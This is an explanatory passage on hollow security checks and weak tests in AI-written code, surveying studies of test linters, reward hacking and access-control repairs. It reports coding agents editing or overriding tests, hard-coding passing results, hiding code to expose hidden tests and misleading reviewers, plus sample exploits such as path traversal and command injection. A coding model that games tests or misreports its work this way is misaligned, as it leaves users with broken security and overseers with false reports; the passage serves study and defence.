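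The 6.4% and the 80.2% measure different things. The Java study counted new test methods and accepted any assertion, including the null checks and true-or-false checks that *All Smoke, No Alarm* calls weak. It also covered only merged requests, so reviewers had already rejected some poor tests. Some of the tests counted as human-written may be AI-written, because the researchers could detect an agent only if it had left a trace such as a branch name or an author account.

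Test smells are design habits that make tests hard to read or maintain, such as a long run of assertions with no message to show which one failed. An earlier study by the same team compared test smells in 6,582 agent-supported and 3,122 human pull requests across four programming languages and found negligible differences. In the larger Java study, agents' pull requests were associated with slightly fewer added smells when they introduced tests and slightly more when they modified existing ones. Both results were close to the threshold of statistical significance, and neither appeared in individual test methods.

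However, test smells are a poor indicator of whether a test is empty. A badly organised test can still catch faults reliably, and the empty three-line test that patches `verify_token` is tidy.

The mutation score, the share of deliberately planted faults that a set of tests catches, is better evidence of how well the tests detect faults. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) compared test suites from three coding agents with a human baseline. The agents averaged about 0.85 on medium-sized projects, against 0.67 for people, and 0.78 on large projects, against 0.62 for people. The available comparisons therefore don't support the claim that coding agents generally write emptier tests than people. But results vary widely between agents and tasks, so the presence of a test file is a poor guide to what it checks.

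Tests often miss the error-handling code that agents add, which matters especially for hollow checks. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) measured which agent-added lines the tests ran. Tests missed 82.3% of the 536 added statements that raise an error in Python and 67.5% of the 80 in Java. They also missed more than 80% of the added lines inside error-handling blocks in both languages, though the Java sample was again small, with 43 lines against 1,356 in Python.

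Many refusal sites are statements that raise errors, so a large share of the refusals in agents' code may never run in a test. In 77.5% of the merged Python pull requests that changed both code and tests, the agents' test changes did not increase coverage of the new code. About three-quarters of those requests added tests, but the added tests did not run any more lines of the new code.

### Lint rules for assertions

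Bhardwaj and colleagues had a build gate that required every module to have a test. They asked AI agents to satisfy the gate's wording while defeating its purpose, without showing them its code. The agents got past it with a test that had no assertion, a test of a different module, an assertion about a standalone calculation, and a renamed source file that left the test importing nothing useful. A gate that only looks for test files cannot catch these, so it has to examine the assertions.

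A linter, a program that flags suspicious patterns in source code without running it, can do some of this work. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) built one for a benchmark in which coding agents receive a finished program and its documentation and must recreate the program from scratch. To grade the results, the researchers had another agent explore the original program and write tests of its behaviour. These tests can legitimately copy expected values from the original program's output, because that program defines correct behaviour and the tests judge a different one.

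The linter has 21 rules. High severity means a test is likely to pass obviously incorrect programs, and medium means its assertions are weak but not necessarily empty. In the table, an exit code is the number a program returns to report success (0) or failure, a golden file is a stored reference output, and a docstring is the description at the top of a Python function.

| Severity | Rule | What it flags |
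|---|---|---|
| High | `no_assertions` | No assertion at all |
| High | `pass_body` | A body that consists only of `pass` |
| High | `trivially_true` | `assert True` or `assert X or True` |
| High | `sole_returncode` | An exit code of 0 as the only requirement |
| High | `returncode_in_list` | Any exit code from a list is acceptable |
| High | `all_assertions_weak` | Only exit codes, lengths or whether text is numeric |
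| High | `short_substring` | A search for fewer than 15 characters of text |
| High | `assertion_disjunction` | `assert A or B` |
| High | `if_no_else` | An assertion under an `if` with no `else` |
| High | `if_else_both_assert` | Assertions in both branches of an `if` |
| High | `try_except_swallow` | An error handler that discards failures |
| High | `golden_written_in_test` | A test that writes its own golden file |
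| High | `golden_no_equality` | A golden file in the docstring but no `==` comparison with it |
| High | `golden_docstring` | A golden file in the docstring but not in the test body |
| Medium | `for_no_guard` | Assertions only in a loop, with no earlier length check |
| Medium | `any_all_no_guard` | `any()` or `all()` on a collection that may be empty |
| Medium | `weak_sole_assertion` | `len(x) > N` as the only assertion |
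| Medium | `relative_length_assertion` | `assert len(x) >= N` |
| Medium | `file_exists_no_content` | A file's existence but not its content |
| Medium | `only_negative_assertions` | Only negative assertions, such as `not in` or `!=` |
| Low | `catches` | A missing or very short "CATCHES:" note in the docstring |

Several of these rules apply to this test of the payroll verifier:

```python
def test_bad_tokens():
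    for token in load_bad_tokens():
        try:
            result = verify_token(token, PUBLIC_KEY, NOW, "payroll")
            assert result is False or result is None
        except Exception:
            pass
```

`try_except_swallow` flags the handler and `assertion_disjunction` flags the `or`, both with high severity. `for_no_guard` flags the loop, which may run zero times, and `catches` flags the missing note. A version that satisfies the rules could look like this:

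```python
def test_bad_tokens():
    """CATCHES: a verifier that has lost one of its four refusals."""
    tokens = load_bad_tokens()
    assert len(tokens) == 4
    for token in tokens:
        assert verify_token(token, PUBLIC_KEY, NOW, "payroll") is False
```

The gutted verifier fails this test on the first token.

Yang and colleagues sent flagged tests back to the agent for revision. They also ran the tests on the original program, which should pass, and on a dummy program, which should fail. These steps cut the average share of a task's tests that the dummy passed from 18.5% to 3.7%. The study reports only the combined effect of the linter and the trial runs, so the linter's own contribution is unknown. Four leading models' pass rates also fell by 20 to 30 percentage points, while their ranking stayed the same.

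The rules suit tests of command-line programs and would raise false alarms elsewhere. If the payroll service returns a reason when it denies access, `assert "expired" in response.text` is a useful assertion, but `short_substring` gives it high severity because "expired" has only seven letters. False alarms mattered little in ProgramBench because an agent rewrote the tests. In an ordinary project, a person may have to decide whether to change the test or silence the rule.

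The rules also miss some hollow tests, including this one:

```python
def test_forged_token():
    """CATCHES: a verifier that accepts a token with a wrong signature."""
    expected = verify_token(FORGED_TOKEN, PUBLIC_KEY, NOW, "payroll")
    assert verify_token(FORGED_TOKEN, PUBLIC_KEY, NOW, "payroll") == expected
```

The test compares the verifier with itself, so it passes whether the verifier is correct, has had its checks removed, or is broken in some other consistent way. None of the 21 rules describes this fault, because the test has an exact comparison, no loop, no handler and a suitable docstring. *All Smoke, No Alarm* would classify it as strong.

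An extra rule could flag two identical calls on either side of `==`, but it would not help when the duplication is spread over several files. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (Oswal, 2026) describes such a case. The software there decides which details of an AI agent's action, such as an email's recipient or subject, may leave the customer's system. It originally read these decisions from a hand-written table. The developers then wrote a generator for the table and a test that the generated table matched the hand-written one.

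That test was sound until they deleted the hand-written table. After that, both sides of the comparison came from the generator, and 49 assertions passed whatever it produced. Nobody had edited the assertions, so a reviewer looking for changes to the tests would have found none.

The developers replaced the comparison with handwritten expected values taken from the reviewed implementation before the switch. These values also come from the program's behaviour, so they would preserve any mistake the reviewers had missed. But they no longer change when the generator does, so a new mistake in the generator makes the test fail.

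Oswal also describes a leak test that searches the software's entire output for identifying values, such as a person's email address, and fails if it finds one. On its own, this test would pass if the output were empty. With the hand-written values, an empty output would fail because they require the permitted details to be present.

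## Why code generators produce checks that always pass

There are five plausible explanations for checks that always pass in AI-written code. Training rewards models for passing tests. The training data contains bad examples. An agent stops working once its tests pass. A missing key, service or specification makes a stub the easiest way forward. And the same model often writes both the code and its tests. Experiments support at least part of every explanation except the one about missing keys, services and specifications, which is conjecture. Most of the experiments used small models or artificial tasks, so they show that a cause can produce such checks but not how often it does in ordinary projects.

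### Training that rewards passing tests

Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that earned a high reward. For programming tasks, the reward often depends on tests. The Qwen Team (2026) describes training its own models this way in *The Verification Horizon*. The team takes a GitHub change that includes a bug fix and tests for it, removes the fix, and asks the model to write its own. The model earns the reward if the tests pass. No person has to grade the answer, so the method works for very large numbers of tasks.

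If `test_valid_token` were the only test of the payroll verifier, a working verifier and `return True` would earn the same reward, and `return True` is far easier to write. This is an opportunity for reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task's measure without doing the task.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, drew attention to reward hacking in a June 2025 report on the leading models of the time. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes one of METR's examples, in which a model misled the program scoring it by replacing the function that tells the time. A model with that kind of access may also be able to replace the scoring program with one that always reports success.

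*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small environment in which models could do that. The task is to combine a set of numbers arithmetically, using each one once, to reach a target. The model can edit both its solution file and the file containing the test. It can solve the puzzle, rewrite the test so that it always returns `True`, or change the target to a number it knows how to reach. Training rewards the model whenever the test passes. The researchers separately check whether the answer solves the original puzzle, but they don't use the result in training. They count a reward hack when the test passes but the answer is wrong.

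Of eight small open models trained this way, six got better at the puzzle and two learned to hack. One of the two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, reached a hacking rate of about 60%, always by changing the target. A reward for passing tests can therefore be enough to cause reward hacking, although it was not in most of these models.

The Qwen Team's figures come from training a working product line. An automated review of one model's attempts flagged tampering with the tests in 3.7% of them and with the evaluation scripts in 8.3%. Attempts with test tampering passed 47% of the time and those with script tampering 41%, compared with 60% for all attempts. If tampering had been an easy way to earn the reward, these pass rates should have been higher. The model may have tampered mostly when it was already failing. Attempts that retrieved a published solution passed 72% of the time, so the reward in this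 training run favored looking up answers over tampering with checks.

Reward hacking may also affect more than code. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in experiments at Anthropic, models that learned to exploit their rewards could go on to misbehave in other ways.

### Bad examples in the training data

Before reinforcement learning, developers often train a model on worked examples, many of them produced by a stronger model. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 puzzle solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were reward hacks. Without being asked to cheat, o4-mini occasionally did so when it could not find a correct solution, for instance by returning a hard-coded `True`. The filter checked only whether the test passed, so it did not remove these hacks.

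The researchers then took the models that had not learned to hack, trained them on these examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct now hacked 96% of the time, almost always by making the test's verification function return `True`. The examples seem to have affected how the model hacked as well as how often, since the 3B model that learned to hack without them had changed the target instead.

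To test whether the hacks in the examples were responsible, Khalifa and colleagues removed them and ran the same reinforcement learning again. Hacking stayed near zero, which is good evidence that those hacks were the cause, at least for this model. Other models were less susceptible. Llama3.1-8B hardly ever hacked even after training on the contaminated examples, and the hacking rates of two smaller models stayed below 20%.

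The cheating also spread to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct copied expected values from the tests or returned fixed answers. Among its solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38% during training. Another AI model judged which solutions cheated, and its agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial.

A broader explanation is that models reproduce insecure code they saw in training. They have almost certainly seen some, but in the comparison with Stack Overflow, the models' token verification was safer than that in the human answers. Testing the broader explanation would require removing the insecure examples and retraining the model, as Khalifa and colleagues did with the hacks.

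### Agents that stop when the tests pass

If a coding agent stops as soon as all the tests pass, its practical goal is a passing run, which usually requires working code but not always. To separate the two, Zhong and colleagues changed tests so that they contradicted the specification. The payroll equivalent would be a specification that requires the service to refuse expired tokens and this test:

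```python
def test_expired_token():
    assert verify_token(EXPIRED_TOKEN, PUBLIC_KEY, NOW, "payroll") is True
```

A correct verifier fails this test, while one with its checks removed passes. The researchers told agents that the specification took priority. They classified any pass as cheating because an agent could pass only by violating the specification.

They made two versions of each task. The "one-off" version changes a single expected value, as above. The "conflicting" version keeps the original assertion and adds one that contradicts it, so no program can pass both without cheating. The tasks came from two existing benchmarks, with 103 self-contained algorithm problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 repairs to real software projects from SWE-bench. The researchers confirmed that the altered SWE-bench tests failed both with the project's original fix and with no change. Agents could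 read and edit the tests, although they were told not to modify them. They could submit up to ten times.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, such as detecting the test's input and returning the expected answer, or counting calls so that the same input gave different results.

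One of GPT-5's solutions put an always-passing check into the program itself. In a task involving Django, a framework for building websites, the altered test required an error code to equal two different strings. GPT-5 wrapped the code in a class whose equality comparison returned `True` for any string. Both assertions passed, but the program could no longer identify a wrapped code by comparing it with a string.

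The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often the models cheated. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time when told to follow the specification and pass all the tests. Both still cheated at least 85% of the time when the phrase about passing the tests was left out. Telling the models to stop and explain any flawed test reduced the rate to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3.

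Letting agents end a task by flagging it for a human also reduced cheating. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. This is the best support for the idea that agents cheat because a passing run is their only way to finish. Allowing several submissions had a smaller effect, raising the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. But even agents limited to one submission could see the tests and usually run them, so this comparison does not remove the pressure to make them pass.

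### Missing keys, services and specifications

Suppose an agent building payroll pages has to write `verify_token` but doesn't have the login server's public key, so it cannot verify the signature on a real token. If the function returns `True`, the agent can finish the pages and demonstrate that they work. It could instead mark the function as a stub or raise an error, but either would leave the task visibly unfinished.

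This explanation is plausible, but neither *ImpossibleBench* nor *Countdown-Code* tested it, because neither withheld a key or a service that the code needed. The closest evidence is that o4-mini sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution, and that some agents cheated less when they could ask for help. But Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on tasks whose original versions were easier, so being stuck on a hard problem does not fully explain the cheating. A direct experiment would give an agent the same tasks with and without the key, and count the stubs in each case.

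Without a specification, the agent may not know what the check should examine. The Qwen Team found training tasks with instructions only a few words long, and others that referred to private Slack discussions the model could not read. Filtering out such tasks, along with those whose tests did not match the instructions, improved the trained model's results on two of three benchmarks. The team did not measure whether the filtering also reduced the number of checks that always pass.

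### One model writing both the code and its tests

A model that writes a verifier that doesn't check a token's audience may also leave that check out of the tests. The verifier then accepts tokens meant for another service, and no test sends it one. A different author might have written that test. The argument about shared blind spots is that a passing test is weaker evidence when the code and the tests have the same author, because both can contain the same mistake.

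A model that can see the faulty code may also copy its behaviour into the tests, as in the earlier example of an expected value taken from the gutted verifier. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this effect with five models and three sets of Python problems. They had the models write solutions and kept wrong ones, excluding any that failed more than half of the reference tests. A model then wrote tests in one of two conditions:

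- In the same conversation as the faulty code, as happens when a user asks an agent for a function and then for its tests.
- In a new conversation containing only the task description.

A test counted as detecting a fault if it failed on the wrong code and passed on a correct solution. Tests from the shared conversation detected about 14% of the faults, and tests written from the description alone detected 25%. All five models did better without the code. Average line coverage was above 95% for every model in both conditions, so the difference did not come from how much of the program the tests ran.

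In a related comparison, tests that models wrote from both the task description and the code detected only about two percentage points more faults than tests written from the code alone. This suggests that the models relied mainly on the code once they could see it. Asking them to reason step by step, or to check their tests afterwards, did not close the gap with tests written from the description alone.

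The experiment is strong evidence that seeing faulty code makes a model's tests worse. It is weaker evidence of shared blind spots, because Konstantinou and colleagues did not compare models testing their own code with models testing another's. Tests written without access to the code still missed three-quarters of the faults, which is consistent with shared blind spots. But the researchers deliberately chose faults that are hard to catch, so other test writers might have missed many of them too. The faults were also ordinary wrong outputs rather than hollow checks, which may be easier to catch if the model writing the test works from the specification and expects the check to refuse.

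### Reward hacking in newer models

Developers now report reward hacking in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic gives its models coding tasks that they cannot complete honestly and records how often they cheat. The table combines figures from *Reward Hacking*, which summarizes the results for Claude Mythos Preview, and from the technology site AllThings.How, which covered Opus 4.7.

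| Model | Cheating rate, no extra instruction | Cheating rate, told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

Opus 4.7 was no more honest than its predecessor by default, but it followed an instruction not to cheat far more often. In its system card for GPT-5.6, as quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

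Cheating has also made it harder to measure what models can do. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The result depended on how METR scored those attempts:

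| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Its examples of cheating mostly involve obtaining answers. In one task, the model revealed the hidden tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

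The newest models seem to cheat less. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) used AI judges to check passing attempts for evidence that the agent had knowingly exploited a weakness in the benchmark. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, they found such an attempt in 24% of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 had passed, 73% for Claude Fable 5 and 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra.

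Luo and colleagues do not attribute the fall to better-behaved models, because the runs differed in whether agents could access the internet or the project's history, where many agents found the original fix. Before the two newest models appeared, METR warned that a sharp drop in visible misbehaviour could instead mean that models had learned to evade detection.

### From laboratory rates to everyday code

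The 54% cheating rate applies only to impossible tasks, so it doesn't measure how often agents cheat in everyday work. If one everyday task in a hundred had tests that contradicted its specification, and agents cheated on 54% of those, they would cheat in this way on about one task in 200. Nobody has established the proportion of such tasks, and it probably varies widely between projects.

Reward hacking rates also depend heavily on the setting. Luo and colleagues report that in METR's 2025 data, o3 hacked 30.4% of its runs on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another. One possible reason is that o3 could see the scoring function in the first set. Everyday programming is similar in that agents can usually read a project's tests and often edit them. But unlike in a benchmark, a user can answer questions or correct a bad test.

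Many of the recorded hacks would not leave behind a check that always passes. Most of the cheating in the SWE-bench Pro study consisted of finding the original fix in the project's history. Copying that fix invalidates the benchmark score, but the copied code may work well. The methods in *ImpossibleBench* are more relevant because an edited test or a comparison that always succeeds would remain in the project after the agent finished.

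Review would catch some of these, but not reliably. Zhong and colleagues asked two Claude models to identify cheating in records of agents' work. The models caught 86% to 89% of it on the LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks, which are closer to real software development. In one case the agent defended the wrong behaviour as "backward compatibility", and the reviewing model accepted the explanation.

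Evidence from real projects is less alarming than the laboratory rates, at least for tests without assertions. Milanese and colleagues found that such tests were less common in the agent-supported pull requests they studied, but their comparison does not cover hollow checks in the program itself.

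## What hollow checks do to authentication, authorization and input validation

The harm from a hollow check depends on what it guards. Authentication checks establish who is making a request, authorization checks decide whether that person may do what they ask, and input validation decides whether the program can safely use the data they send. Certificate checks instead protect the user from a fake server.

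### What an outsider gains

If the signature check on tokens is hollow, an outsider can forge a token in anyone's name, and the service's log records that name. If the forger poses as the director, the log shows the director opening salary records, and the director has noticed nothing to report. The login server has no record of issuing the token, but someone has to compare its records with the service's log to discover this.

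If a password check accepts everything, an attacker needs only a username, which is often an email address. Session checks can fail in a similar way. After login, a website usually recognises a browser by a cookie, a small piece of data sent with each request. If the site reads the user's name from the cookie without checking that it issued the cookie, an attacker can write one with another user's name and get into that account. In both cases, the log records what looks like an ordinary login or visit. With a hollow password check, the log may also show that failed logins have stopped, which is suspicious on a busy site because people mistype passwords every day. An alarm that detects only too many failed logins will miss this.

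A certificate is a signed statement from a trusted organisation, called a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a domain name such as a bank's. A banking app should check the authority's signature and confirm that the name matches the site it is meant to reach. If the app accepts any certificate, the operator of a fake Wi-Fi hotspot can pose as the bank, read or change each message, and pass it on to the real bank. The customer sees the correct balance over an encrypted connection, and the bank's log shows a login with the right password.

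Someone who exploits a hollow permission check may well have a legitimate account. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in OpenEMR, software for medical practices, that let a patient reach another patient's appointment by changing a number in the request. The permission check was missing, but a hollow one would have let the same request through. The log would show a patient who logged in properly and opened an appointment. To spot the problem, a reader of the log would need to check whether the appointment belonged to that patient, which the program failed to do.

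When an input check is hollow, what an attacker gains depends on where the input goes. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) includes a function written by Google's Gemini that takes an image name from a web address and returns the file with that name. The function rejects a request with no name but never examines the name itself, so an outsider who asks for `../../etc/passwd` can read a system file outside the image folder. Adding a function called `is_safe_name` that always returned `True` would leave the code just as vulnerable but make it look protected. Web servers usually log the address of each request, so someone checking the log could find this attack. If the same text were sent in the body of a request, it would often not be logged.

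### Why users complain about the opposite fault

Liu and colleagues define access-control faults by comparing two decisions. Let *P*(*q*) be the decision that the intended policy makes about a request *q*, and *P*<sub>impl</sub>(*q*) the decision that the code makes. Two kinds of disagreement are possible:

- **Under-restriction:** *P*(*q*) = deny, but *P*<sub>impl</sub>(*q*) = allow.
- **Over-restriction:** *P*(*q*) = allow, but *P*<sub>impl</sub>(*q*) = deny.

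A check that always passes can cause only under-restriction, which gives legitimate users nothing to complain about.

Liu and colleagues describe a faulty permission check in OpenEMR. In March 2023, its developers added the check to the prescription pages but looked up the permission under the wrong name, `prescriptions` instead of `rx`, so it refused physicians who should have had access. A user reported the problem in May under the title "Physician Can't Fill Up Prescriptions", and it was corrected the next day.

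Apache InLong, a system for moving data between other systems, had the opposite fault. In April 2023 its developers added permission checks to stop users from deleting each other's data sources, but they overlooked a related operation called `forceDelete`, which stayed unprotected for more than three years. The researchers found it only because several AI-written patches for the 2023 fault also protected `forceDelete`, although nobody had asked for that.

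Over-strict checks can also last a long time, although somebody is likely to report them sooner if they block more requests. Another OpenEMR patch denied patients access to their own appointment only when it came first in a list, and the developers didn't correct it for nearly two years.

### Certificate checks that accepted any server

Hollow checks caused serious trouble long before AI models wrote much code. *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues, 2012) examined how programs other than web browsers validate certificates. Many programs connected even when given certificates that should have failed, including one that a legitimate authority had issued for an unrelated domain. *SSL Certificate Validation* (Pendleton, 2012) quotes the main conclusion, that validation was "completely broken in many critical software applications and libraries".

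The vulnerable software handled money and business data. Georgiev and colleagues list Amazon's Java library for its EC2 cloud service, every cloud client built on that library, and the Amazon and PayPal toolkits that online shops used to send payment details for processing. An attacker on the network path could impersonate the payment processor and forward each payment to the real processor, so customers would have had no reason to suspect anything.

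One cause was a setting in curl, a widely used library for network connections:

```php
curl_setopt($ch, CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST, true);
```

This line does not turn on the comparison of host names, though it appears to. The option took three values, 0, 1 and 2, and only 2 made the comparison. Curl's lead developer explained that several programs in *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* treated the option as an on/off switch and set it to true, which equals 1 (Stenberg, 2012). With that value, curl checked only that the certificate contained some name. The name check was therefore hollow, but the certificate check around it was only weak, because curl could still verify the authority's signature. An attacker could get past both with a genuine certificate for their own domain.

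Android apps had a blunter version:

```java
public void checkServerTrusted(X509Certificate[] chain, String authType) {
}
```

Android's networking code calls this method to check whether a server is trustworthy, and the method rejects a server by raising an error. An empty body never raises one, so it accepts every certificate. Fahl, Harbach and colleagues (2012), in *Why Eve and Mallory Love Android*, scanned 13,500 popular free apps and found potentially vulnerable code in 1,074 of them, or 8%. In 790 the code accepted all certificates, and in the other 284 it accepted any host name as long as a trusted authority had signed the certificate. A scan can't establish that an app uses the code it contains, so they also attacked 100 apps by hand and succeeded with 41.

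A later case involved a verification tool, cosign. Developers use it to sign software packages and attach signed statements about them, such as a list of components or the result of a security scan. A company can then refuse to install any package that lacks the statement it requires. According to the August 2022 advisory for CVE-2022-35929, cosign could report success when a package had no statement of the requested type, as long as it had a validly signed statement of another type. Like the payroll verifier with an empty list of checks, cosign reported no error because it had nothing of the right type to examine. A package with only a signed scan result could therefore pass as having a signed component list.

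### Security repairs that pass their tests

Incidents in AI-written products are poor evidence about hollow checks. A public vulnerability record normally lists the product and the weakness, but not whether a person or a model wrote the faulty line. When a news report describes strangers being able to read a company's data, the cause could equally be a missing check or a hollow one. In an experiment, researchers know which model wrote the code and can read the code themselves.

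*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agent frameworks, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, on 150 Python security tasks. In 85 tasks the agent had to write a secure version of insecure code, and in the other 65 it had to repair a published vulnerability. The researchers excluded 20 runs without valid output, which left 1,030.

If a result parsed and passed the available functional tests, the researchers ran a security scanner on it and calculated a risk score from patterns in the code, such as user input near a command that could execute it. These steps flagged 252 results. Manual review confirmed that 170 were "silent failures", which passed the functional tests but were insecure.

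| Category | Cases | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 82 | Left out a protection or kept a dangerous call |
| Introduction | 52 | Added a vulnerability that was not there before |
| Inadequacy | 36 | Added a defence that an attacker can bypass |

None of these categories corresponds to hollow checks. The clearest cases of absence are 26 omissions in which a security control or the cleaning of input was missing. Another 42 omissions kept a dangerous call from the original code, and there the line between absent and hollow becomes hard to draw. Agents often made cosmetic changes around the call, such as renaming variables or adding a length limit. A payroll version might look like this:

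```python
def print_report(month):
    if len(month) > 50:
        raise ValueError("month too long")
    os.system("make-report " + month)
```

The last line passes the text to the operating system as a command. A user who enters `june; cat salaries.csv`, which is only 22 characters long, gets both the June report and the salary file. If the programmer meant the length limit to block injected commands, it is hollow, because its result doesn't depend on whether the text contains a command. If the limit was meant only to keep names short, it works, but the code has no defence against injected commands. Bai and colleagues do not report how many of the 42 cases had such a limit, so the number of hollow checks is unknown even under a generous definition.

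The 36 inadequate defences were present, and at least those given as examples were weak rather than hollow, because they stop some attacks but miss others. One agent tried to keep file requests inside a folder by comparing the paths as plain text. Another allowed only certain commands but ran them in a way that still permitted injection.

Bai and colleagues argue that a defence an attacker can bypass may be riskier in practice than no defence, because reviewers may assume the problem is solved. That is plausible, and it would apply even more to hollow checks. The study supports it only indirectly, because its risk score doesn't measure whether anyone was misled. Inadequate defences had the highest average score, 17.7, compared with 10.7 for omissions and 8.0 for introductions. But the score rises when user input and a dangerous call occur together, and 33 of the 36 inadequate defences were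 in code that handles input.

Ten of the introduced vulnerabilities were secrets written directly into the code, such as passwords and signing keys. A token verifier with a hardcoded signing key can compare signatures correctly, but anyone who reads the source can make a signature that passes. Testing the verifier with a badly signed token would not reveal this flaw.

The 170 failures amount to 16.5% of the runs, but that rate can't be used to estimate how often agents write insecure code. The researchers picked later tasks partly to find more examples of unusual failures, GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and just 26 tasks accounted for 107 of the failures. The study is more informative about review. Most of the failures from multi-agent systems had passed through a reviewer agent, which rarely flagged the security problem.

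### Login systems from coding assistants

Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, studied authentication directly. They asked four coding assistants to build a small website with registration, login and a private dashboard. The assistants were Google Antigravity, Cursor, OpenAI Codex and GitHub Copilot. Copilot ran with two different Claude models, which made five set-ups. Each received four kinds of prompt:

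1. A basic request for a working site.
2. The same request with the word "secure" added.
3. The second request plus guidelines drawn from NIST's standard for digital identity.
4. A follow-up in which the model audited its own code against those guidelines and revised it.

The researchers checked the source code of the resulting websites against a list of security controls and then attacked the running sites. Every site kept user input separate from its database commands, which blocks a common kind of injection, and every site cleared the session at logout. Protection against password guessing was much less common. With the basic prompt, none of the five set-ups locked an account after repeated failed logins. One did when the prompt said "secure", four did with the guidelines, and all five did after the audit.

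These results concern missing protections. The study scores each control 1, 0.5 or 0 for full, partial or no compliance. If a site counted failed logins but never checked the count, its lockout would be hollow, but the results would not distinguish it from a missing or half-finished one. The list of controls also omits whether the login page rejects a wrong password and whether the dashboard blocks visitors who haven't logged in, the two checks that would do the most damage if they were hollow.

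One of the attacks can also succeed against a working session check. The researchers copied a logged-in user's cookie into another browser and called the site vulnerable if it accepted the copy. But a working check normally accepts a valid cookie, even a stolen one. To expose a hollow check, they would have had to send an invented cookie.

Singh and colleagues conclude that thorough security strictly requires the self-audit. Their table shows the best results after that step, but it reports only one result for each combination of set-up and prompt, so a repeat could have come out differently.

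Morkonda and colleagues cover more models, but they also don't single out hollow checks, because they counted weaknesses by CWE entry. They gave 81 Python prompts to seven AI tools and found vulnerabilities in the code from all seven, most of them of high or critical severity. Seven prompts targeted missing authentication and five targeted improper input validation. To detect missing authentication, the researchers relied partly on GPT-4o, which was one of the models under test.

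### Generated patches for broken access control

Liu and colleagues come closest to separating absent checks from useless ones. They collected 46 real access-control vulnerabilities from six web applications and asked eight models and two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to repair them. The models received a different amount of help in each of three conditions. Every system attempted each repair three times, and 2,735 of the resulting patches could be applied and built.

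Exploiting such a vulnerability causes no crash or error message, so the researchers needed another way to tell whether an attack had worked. They put a random, unguessable string into the victim's record, ran the attack, and checked whether the attacker received it. For attacks that changed data, they looked for the attacker's string in the database. A separate functional test checked that a legitimate user could still do the same task.

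| Attack | Legitimate use | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Works | 1,925 | 70.4% |
| Succeeds | Works | 588 | 21.5% |
| Blocked | Broken | 169 | 6.2% |
| Succeeds | Broken | 53 | 1.9% |

The second row matters most for hollow checks. The original, vulnerable software also passed the functional tests, so a patch that changed nothing would pass them too. If the patches had been tested without the attack, these 588 would have looked as good as the 1,925 successful ones. The applications' own tests would not reliably have helped either. Liu and colleagues note that such tests rarely cover the operation and user roles involved in a particular vulnerability.

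Before looking at any patches, the researchers listed the places each repair had to protect. An AI model then classified all 588 failed patches, and three human reviewers checked a sample of 108. In that sample, a majority of the reviewers agreed with the model every time on whether a patch had covered every place on the list. About 270 of the failed patches (46%) left at least one place without any new protection. The other 318 or so added something at every place, but the attack still worked.

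Not all of those 318 are hollow. Some applied the wrong rule, and others checked at the wrong moment or relied on an unsuitable function. The study's labels describe what went wrong with the repair, but no label is specific to checks that accept everything. The 270 could also include hollow checks in the places they did cover. The data therefore show that a check can easily be present and useless, but not how often it is useless because it is hollow.

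At least one patch clearly was hollow. XWiki, a program for shared documents, had a fault that let a disabled account become active again. Kimi K2.7-Code, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, tried to fix it with this condition:

```java
userObject.getIntValue("disabled", 0) == 1
```

The line looks up a property called `disabled` and uses 0 if it finds none. XWiki has no such property. It stores an account's state under `active`, where 0 means disabled. The lookup therefore returned 0 for every account, the comparison with 1 was always false, and the patch refused nobody. A reviewer would have to know XWiki's property names to see the fault.

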